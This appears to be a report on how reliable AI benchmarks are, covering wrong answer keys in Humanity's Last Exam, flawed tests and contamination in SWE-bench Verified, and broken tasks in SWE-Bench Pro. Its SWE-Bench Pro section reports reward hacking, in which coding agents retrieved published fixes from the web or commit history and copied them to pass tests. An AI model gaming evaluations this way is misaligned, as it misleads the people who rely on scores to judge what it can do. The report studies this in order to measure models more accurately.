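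When Humanity's Last Exam launched, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores were low partly by design, because both models had been used to filter out questions they could answer. They still scored above zero mainly because a model that fails a question once may get it right the next time. The best launch result, 13.4% on the questions without images, came from o3-mini, which had not been used for filtering.

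Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. This was slightly too early, as Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record on 12 February 2026 with 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In late 2026, the best score on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, is 54.8%, with a margin of 1.9 points.

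The runner-up has 46.5%, so the exam still separates the best model from the rest. The next four models score between 44% and 46.5%, too close to the runner-up to rank. Gains in the top score have slowed, from about 40 points in the first year to about 6 since February. Wrong answer keys may partly explain the slowdown, although the two records may also come from different test setups.

### Audits of the answers

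FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, carried out the best-known audit after testing its agents on the exam and finding some of the official answers puzzling. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse checked all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using one of its agents and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse blamed how the organisers had selected the questions. *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* (The Decoder) reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set.

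A conflict with the literature doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues point out that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which an outsider can't look up. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while an auditor might look for a perfect answer. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

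The organisers had also run their own audits. They gave 300 questions to experts at leading US research universities and let the contributors respond to any objections. They used the results to remove or revise similar questions throughout the exam, then audited another 300. They estimated from this that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of 300, the margin of error is about 4 points either way.

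In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18%. It rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which is closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. Letting contributors respond can stop reviewers from rejecting a correct answer they misunderstood. But contributors had a stake in keeping their questions, so the organisers' figures may be too low.

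The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked all 2,500 questions. It came from a team at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the written solution, while several AI models each tried eight times to reproduce the answer. In-house experts then made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that could be fixed, two expert teams independently proposed repairs and the in-house experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The team could not settle the remaining 689.

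One of the repaired questions was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The contributor asked for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The official answer was "less than 1", because small differences in how the hardware calculates can change the result. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a model that gave the theoretical answer was marked wrong.

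More than 668 of the 2,500 answers were right, because many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. The published results allow an estimate of how many repairs do affect scores. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on the whole exam and 29.9 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, so those questions must make up about 26% of the exam (7.8 divided by 29.9). Most of the other models' results give nearly the same figure. The 26% covers text-only questions and includes some with only formatting errors, so it probably overstates the share of wrong answers.

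The last column below uses this 26% to calculate each model's score on the questions that the repairs left alone.

| Model | Whole exam, before and after repairs | Repaired questions, before and after | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% | 40% |
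| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% | 24% |

All five models do better on the repaired questions than on the others, and for Grok 4.1 Fast the difference is 19 points. One would expect this, because an easy question could get through the exam's filter only if its answer key was wrong. The repaired questions are therefore likely to include more easy ones.

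Other explanations are possible. AI models helped to propose and check the repairs, so the new answers may be biased towards what models tend to say. The "other" questions also include many of the 689 unresolved ones, and wrong answer keys among those would lower the models' scores.

### What a score means when some answers are wrong

The audits use different definitions, but an error rate of 15% to 25% would fit most of them. If *s* is a model's score, *e* the share of questions with a wrong key and *m* the rate at which the model matches a wrong key, its accuracy on the sound questions is

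(s − em)/(1 − e)

For the current best score of 54.8%, with *m* still at 2%, this gives 64% if the error rate is 15% and 72% if it is 25%. A perfect model would score about 85% and 76%, respectively. The exam therefore has 21 to 31 points of headroom, rather than the 45 between the raw score and 100%. The uncertainty about the error rate also matters more than the leaderboard's margin of 1.9 points, so another careful audit would be more useful than more questions.

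Live Science's report that experts score around 90% in their own fields looks doubtful for the same reason. If experts disagree with 15% of the official answers, they should score 85% at most.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. Zhai and colleagues found that the repairs raised every model's score without reversing the order of any two. The repairs did narrow some gaps, including Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, which fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

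Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. The exam asks models to state how confident they are in each answer, and Phan and colleagues reported that the models of early 2025 were often very sure of wrong answers. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. In many of these cases, the model had confidently given the right answer but been marked wrong because of an error in the key.

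If a model ever scores well above the ceiling, the estimated error rate may have been too high, or the model may have learned the published answers, including the wrong ones. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect such overfitting, but Scale Labs doesn't publish scores for that set.

### Several versions of one exam

The organisers now maintain a version called HLE-Rolling, last updated in September 2026. Over the past year they have fixed errors in it and replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Corrections tend to raise scores and harder questions tend to lower them, so old and new scores aren't comparable, as with Terminal-Bench 4.0.

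Artificial Analysis ranks models by a combined index of nine benchmarks. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists yet another version of the exam among the nine, a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. The index no longer includes the original exam or GPQA Diamond. With the Alibaba and FutureHouse versions, there are now at least five sets of questions derived from the same exam. Each revised set is probably more accurate than the original, but a developer who reports "a score on Humanity's Last Exam" has to say which version it used.

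### Fewer people can check harder questions

Experts in the relevant field did not give GPQA's official answer about a third of the time. The people who know most about a subject are hard to hire for benchmark work because they usually have good jobs and little need for extra income. Some contributors to Humanity's Last Exam wrote questions about results from their own laboratories, and perhaps nobody else can confirm those answers without repeating the experiments.

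The 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues left open show where this problem is worst. They repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where independent experts can reliably reach the same answer. Among the questions that failed their first check, they marked about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. They could usually tell whether an answer was right in mathematics and biology, where more than a third of the answers they examined at this stage were wrong.

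Checking also gets more expensive as questions get harder. GPQA's validators needed about 15 minutes per question. If a harder question takes each of two validators three hours at $100 an hour, checking it costs $600, or $1.5 million for an exam of 2,500 questions. That is three times the prize fund of Humanity's Last Exam.

FutureHouse and Alibaba both used AI models for part of the work, and this will probably become more common. On GPQA Diamond, the best model now scores 15 points higher than the experts who validated the questions. When such a model disagrees with an answer key, the key may well be wrong. But if benchmark makers correct keys to match the models' answers, they can no longer detect mistakes the models share. Even fewer people are qualified to check research-level mathematics, the subject of FrontierMath.

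## SWE-bench Verified: test answers in the training data

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam needed experts to write every question and answer. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, instead reuses work that programmers had already done. Each task is a real bug report or feature request, and the grader is a set of software tests that came with the real fix. But the reports, fixes and tests were public before the benchmark existed, so models could train on them. OpenAI released the most widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and asked other developers to stop too.

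### From a GitHub issue to a task

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user who finds a bug opens an "issue", and a programmer who fixes it submits a "pull request" containing the new code. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after applying each fix, and kept only the fixes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

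The model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the project's code from before the fix, averaging 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a set of edits to that code. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed on the old code and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes. In 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

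The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, often after a discussion that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue reports that the library ignores a setting. To pass, a patch must raise a warning with the exact wording that the programmers agreed on in the pull request, but the issue doesn't mention a warning.

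To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks chosen at random. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded any task that received a 2 or 3 from any reviewer. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including other problems, OpenAI excluded 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. To select the final 500, it kept as many of the longest tasks as possible and chose the rest at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced developer more than an hour.

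GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the reviewers had removed broken tasks and not just hard ones. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that the internet text used to train models probably included some of the tasks.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out why, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. A second team checked every problem the engineers reported.

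They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for features the issue didn't specify. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The test for the task pylint-4551 depends on a function name that the issue never mentions. Pyreverse, a component of the Python code checker Pylint, draws diagrams of a program's structure. The issue asks for pyreverse to read type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed it wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file starts by importing a function of that name. If a model solves the problem with a function of any other name, the import fails and the test file can't run. A model can therefore pass only by guessing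 the name or having seen it in training.

Tests that are too wide usually come from pull requests that fixed several things at once. The task sympy-18199 describes one bug in a mathematics library, but the original pull request resolved three issues and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

All of these tasks had passed the 2024 review, which excluded any task that even one reviewer rated as severely flawed. Three reviewers had therefore missed flaws that a larger group found later, when it knew which tasks a strong model kept failing.

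The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a model failed them, and choosing tasks that way concentrates the faulty ones, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of these and passed every other task would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which seemed to leave less than 3 points for improvement.

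### Scores above 84%

Several models have since scored above that threshold. The table uses scores from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview and its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The last column shows the smallest number of flawed tasks each model must have passed, assuming it passed all 418 tasks outside the flawed group.

| Model | Score | Tasks passed, of 500 | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
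|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 403 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 404 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 470 | about 52 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 478 | about 60 |

Mythos 5 must have passed nearly three-quarters of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed. It may have remembered details of the original fixes, or it may have been good at guessing them. For example, the pylint test imports `get_annotation` together with `get_visibility`, so the name `get_annotation` fits the style of the file. The reviewers may also have been too strict, since their standard was "extremely difficult or impossible" and some tasks may only have been difficult. The total score can't distinguish between these explanations.

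Differences in which tasks companies ran make older scores harder to compare, but they don't explain the highest scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI ran GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because the rest didn't work on the companies' computers. A model that passed 80% of 477 tasks could score from 76.3% to 80.9% on all 500. Anthropic's later releases used the full set.

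An uncertain ceiling also makes it hard to interpret a higher score. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, one commenter described a method for converting scores on the benchmark into the length of task a model can complete half the time. The estimate rose from 6 hours for Opus 4.6 to 34 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method because it could give almost any result without a known ceiling, and hadn't been sure that a score of 93.9% was possible.

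### Probing models for the answers

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months. One of them, django-14725, concerns Django, a popular framework for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and the model implemented it.

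To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, original fix and tests. It had up to 15 turns to try different prompts to get the other model to produce details of the task. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its own prompts. OpenAI staff then read the published examples.

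All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples differ in what they prove. In the clearest one, Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID and wrote out a description of the problem and the correct change, including the file and line numbers.

The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. The prompt included the hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", which nearly gives away the fix. GPT-5.2 produced the right two lines of code, and OpenAI calls this the exact patch. But the real fix puts those lines after the step that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put them before it, so some valid logins would fail.

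Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment and the lines below it word for word. The real fix deletes those lines, and the prompt had already mentioned stopping the behaviour they cause. Opus had therefore memorised the old code, which a model can read during the test anyway. Already knowing which file to open still saves the model some searching.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks had strong evidence of contamination, so its probe shows that contamination exists but not how common it is. A model that outputs an answer after 15 turns of questioning may not use that answer in an ordinary run.

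### Exact recall and familiarity

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the tasks that showed signs of a leak. They gave models a task's ID and a small part of the issue, without access to the code, then gradually revealed the rest. Human experts compared each response with the hidden fix. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed some evidence of a leak, such as the names of the affected files or functions. For more than 18%, the model produced parts of the actual patch or details of the tests.

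The milder kind of leak is therefore much more common. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a similar result by Liang and colleagues, in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for this benchmark and up to 53% of the time for code outside it. The 53% figure suggests that models can often use general knowledge of how programmers organise projects to work out where a file is.

To measure how much a model's familiarity with the projects helps it, Chen and colleagues disguised them. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, changed the order of functions within files and rewrote some of the code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translated the model's commands back into the original names, so the researchers could still grade the result with the same tests.

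With all the changes combined, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%. New names accounted for most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own in the three models tested, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points. Models also needed many more steps. In the two models for which the extra steps were broken down, more than 80% went into navigating the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

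To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new GitHub issues. All the tasks were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.3% with and without the disguise. That is only 19 solved tasks, and the same proportional drop as before would have been four or five tasks, so this result is suggestive at best. The number of steps is better evidence, because it rose by only 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on the old ones.

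Some of the lost points reflected real skill. A human programmer who has worked with Django for years also fixes its bugs faster, and a company that uses Django benefits from a model that knows it well. But the model will do worse on a company's private code, which it doesn't know as well, so people who read the score as a measure of general programming ability will overestimate that ability.

Remembering details of the fix helps a model most when the tests are flawed. A model can solve a well-designed task without having seen the fix, but in pylint-4551 a solution passes only if its helper function has the name the tests expect. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they had information missing from the issue.

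### Detecting contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Only the developer can do this, and a search for exact text misses paraphrases and doesn't show whether the model benefited. Anthropic found most of the question-answer pairs from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, in its training data. It then rewrote 100 questions to change the answers, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two competitors scored higher on the new versions than on the originals, so memorised answers had probably helped little.

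Outsiders can look for copying by comparing a model's patches with the original fixes. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, reports text overlap of only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes this as a sign that models weren't copying. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker* that such comparisons are unreliable, because a model can reach a similar patch by reasoning from the issue, or remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. Some issues also contain the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a manual review that found it in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches.

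Other methods check how well the model predicts a text, since it should predict text from its training data better. They require the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which most commercial models don't provide. Wu and colleagues tried four such methods on open models with known training data. On SWE-bench Verified, the methods identified the fixes the models had seen about as accurately as chance.

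BenchChecker relies mainly on the history of the code. AI developers usually train on recent copies of public projects, so a fix that was still in the code when training data collection ended was probably in the data. BenchChecker first checks that the model trained on the project at all, by having it complete rare snippets that appear several times in the code. Every closed model passed this check for every project in the benchmark. BenchChecker then looks for the fix in the last copy of the code before the cutoff date.

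For most of the leading models of 2025, this method classified 326 of the 500 tasks as contaminated. On the other 174, the top ten leaderboard entries scored 5.2% to 11.8% lower, relative to their original scores. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet had the largest drop, from 70.4% to 62.1%.

Part of this drop comes from the clean set being harder, rather than from memory. Tasks that take one to four hours make up 14.4% of the 174 clean tasks but 8.4% of the full benchmark. Weighting the clean-task scores at each difficulty level by the full benchmark's mix reduces the Claude 4 Sonnet agent's drop from 8.3 points to 5.3, and that of the leaderboard's top entry from 4.1 to 1.2.

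Wu and colleagues also report that all ten entries lost more than 20% of their score on tasks that take one to four hours. But there are few such tasks. The top entry went from 19 of 42 solved to 9 of 25.

The loss was 42.5% for a model from 2023 and 5.2% for the best one from 2025, which Wu and colleagues attribute to newer models generalising better. Remembering answers also helps less once a model can solve most tasks without doing so. Training on a fix didn't guarantee success. All ten entries failed the same 30 tasks even though the fixes were probably in the training data, and in 16 of those cases the agent had looked for the bug in the wrong place.

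The main evidence on frontier models comes from Anthropic's test of its own models. A Claude model compared every patch with the original fix and estimated the probability that it was memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic removed a task if any attempt by any of the models it compared looked memorised. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original lead on Verified was 13.1 points.

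Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, and most of the lead seems to be real. But the method can't detect the milder help a model gets from familiarity, and a lead can remain even if both scores are inflated. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks that the older models failed.

These studies estimate the effect at about 1 to 14 points, depending on the model and on whether familiarity counts as part of it. That is small compared with the rise in scores from 2% to 95% since 2023, even allowing for the easier task set. OpenAI's claim that further gains mostly reflect exposure to the benchmark goes beyond the evidence, but an effect of a few points is enough to change the ranking of the top models.

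### Keeping answers out of the training data

Benchmark makers can add a canary string to their files, a unique piece of text that lets developers find those files and filter them out of training data. OpenAI recommends this along with password protection. Both depend on developers' cooperation, and copies of the questions often lose the string. Neither method can protect SWE-bench, because its answers are fixes that are already part of Django and the other projects. Developers want their models to know the current version of Django, and a model trained on that code is also trained on the answers.

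Comparing a model's scores on issues from before and after its training cutoff can test for memorisation without filtering. If the model does much better on the older issues, it may have memorised their answers. Jimenez and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found little difference for most models. Claude 2 solved 4.9% of older tasks and 4.2% of newer ones when told which files to edit, but scores that low could reveal little about memorisation. The method no longer works for Verified because most of its fixes date from before 2023 and nearly all current models have later cutoffs.

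Fresh tasks avoid contamination only until the next generation of models trains on them. Scores on them are also hard to compare with scores on older tasks. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.3% on the new SWE-rebench tasks, but nobody knows how much of the gap is due to contamination and how much to the new tasks being harder.

Rewriting existing tasks keeps the difficulty closer to the original. For *SWE Atlas*, experts wrote new task descriptions, though the code behind the reference solutions was already public. Chen and colleagues go further by disguising the code itself. Using new names for every run would prevent models from memorising any single version. But rewriting the code requires checking that it still behaves the same and contains the bug, so they changed only the parts near the original fix.

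Private tasks with newly written solutions protect best against leaks, but models can still saturate them, and outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. OpenAI now favours such tests, though it admits they are expensive. In the meantime, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where its probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit found about 30% of the tasks broken.

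## SWE-Bench Pro: a replacement withdrawn within five months

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation that July because of an audit. The audit found so many faulty tasks that a model relying only on the instructions and its own skill would have struggled to score above 75%.

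### What Scale AI changed

SWE-Bench Pro keeps the format of SWE-bench, but its tasks are longer. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Every task in SWE-Bench Pro needs a change of at least ten lines, and the average reference fix changes 107 lines across four files. The public tasks cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. No project contributes more than 100 of them, so a model gains less from knowing one project well.

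OpenAI had removed vaguely described tasks from SWE-bench. For SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI instead had people rewrite such tasks, adding a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests call. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that reject valid solutions when the model has to guess such details. The additions may also have made some tasks easier by describing how to solve them.

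To limit contamination, Scale AI split the 1,865 tasks into three sets. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale AI expected these licences to discourage companies from training on the code. The 858 held-out tasks are secret, but they also come from open-source projects, so their fixes are public. Only the 276 commercial tasks, from code that Scale AI bought from 18 startups, have private fixes. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial one. Scale AI presents the commercial score as the more realistic measure, but it may be lower only because the startups' tasks are harder.

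OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro because no model in its contamination probe could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The probe tested only what models remembered, not whether the hidden tests were fair or whether an agent could find the fix while working on the task.

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI first ran an automatic filter on all 731 public tasks. The filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

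Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then investigated the flagged tasks. They could read the project's code, run the tests and study how models had failed. This helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one a programmer could fill by reading nearby code. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

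Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They first judged each task from its description, tests and reference fix, and could then consult the filter's analysis. They classed 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark's public set.

The faults chosen by the engineers and the agents overlapped in 74% of cases. OpenAI concluded that the agents found the same broad problems as people but reported fewer of them. That is plausible, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any faults the filter missed. The engineers also saw only suspect tasks, which may have made them more likely to report faults. Including tasks known to be sound would have shown how often each group reported faults in sound tasks.

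OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check for something the instructions leave out | Too low |
| Misleading prompt | The instructions contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour | Too low |
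| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested change | Too high |

The prompt for a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, is misleading because it asks for one space where the test expects two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Another task, from the forum software NodeBB, has tests with low coverage. The task is to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one can pass.

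The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. By the engineers' count, the main fault in another 180 tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, makes the tests reject good work. A model that failed all 180 and passed every other task would score about 75%. The same calculation with the agents' counts gives about 77%.

### Earlier warnings

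The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an outside critic who had audited 100 random tasks urged developers not to switch to it. The most common fault in that audit was tests that barely checked the requested change. OpenAI more often found tests that were too strict, possibly because its filter relied partly on failed attempts, which don't reveal tests that wrongly accept a patch. The critic also found a task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, whose tests require a wrong answer. The number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the "is not one of" check should return true, but the tests pass only if it returns false. The project's original code had this bug, and its tests had been written to match.

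In May 2026, Datacurve compared SWE-Bench Pro with its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each and ran ten model setups three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

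At those rates, a model that always wrote a correct patch would score 76% on SWE-Bench Pro, almost exactly the ceiling implied by OpenAI's count. The match is partly luck, because the 24% rate of wrong rejections comes from a sample of only 30 tasks. If a few bad tasks cause most of the wrong rejections, that rate has a margin of error of about 15 points. Datacurve also had an interest in making its own benchmark look better.

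Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code. The Decoder reports that after Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 running in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro.

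### How models scored 80%

A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks. Even if the model solved every task outside the group of 180, it must have passed at least 36 within it. Low-coverage tests can't explain this, because the 75% ceiling already counts every task with such tests as passed.

The best-documented explanation is that agents looked up the fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Reward hacking means passing a test without showing the ability it is meant to measure. An AI auditor read all 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts without knowing which had passed. In 57% of them, the model had found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had searched the commit history, which came with the task and still contained the future fix. Of the successful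 attempts, 63% relied on a retrieved fix.

Jain then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, below the 75% ceiling. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point, so losing access to ordinary online documentation probably mattered little. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a separate attempt to repair the benchmark, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 fell 21.5 points once such shortcuts were blocked.

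Opus 4.8 could have solved many of the tasks on which it copied the solution. It retrieved the fix for about 400 of the tasks it passed, but it passed only about 100 fewer when it could no longer do so. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in another frontier model, which copied the solution from GitHub on 351 tasks and still passed 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

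Jain accepts open web access if a benchmark is meant to test how agents use it, but on SWE-Bench Pro it makes the score reflect both coding ability and the retrieval of known answers. One could argue that agents should be allowed to search the web because programmers do, but when a company finds a new bug in its own code, there is no published fix to copy.

As on SWE-bench Verified, models may also have passed some faulty tasks from memory or by guessing well. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they later corrected. At least one model setup had already solved nine of them.

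The starting score was also misleading. GPT-5 scored 23.3% with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. At a higher reasoning setting, it scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' main results, which had no $2 limit. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 17.6% to 42.7%. A large part of the apparent progress therefore came from giving models a bigger budget.

Scores also depend on the scaffold. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran GPT-5.4 with the commit history hidden and GitHub blocked. The model scored 50.5% with a plain command-line scaffold and 54.7% with Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. According to Wombatech, a site that tracks scores on the benchmark, the 80.3% came from Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's own scaffold. The best score on Scale AI's standard setup was then 59.1%.

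Comparing GPT-5's 41.8% with Opus 4.8's 73.0% in the sealed setup gives a gain of about 31 points. This is a rough estimate, since the scaffolds differed and either model may have remembered some fixes. The gain is still large, but it is only slightly more than half the 57-point gap between the two headline scores.

### Scale AI's repairs

OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting a benchmark that a competitor's model led. But Scale AI found similar problems when it worked with the AI developer Reflection AI on a new version, released in October 2026. Dan and colleagues had AI agents flag suspect tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. After that and a final review of the whole set, they had repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89.

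These 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific changes were to the grading files, for example to stop unrelated tests from running. In 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark, the instructions omitted or contradicted something in the tests, which is close to the 25% from OpenAI's engineers. Another 34 tasks, or 5%, had tests that checked too little.

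The engineers corrected instructions but didn't rewrite tests to match them. They usually discarded a task if the fault lay in its tests. To check a correction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task solved it from the new text alone, and Scale AI kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. One repaired task, from the security scanner Vuls, was to list the applications on a Mac. Agents followed the original instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". None of the setups tested earlier had solved the task, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved it once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending.

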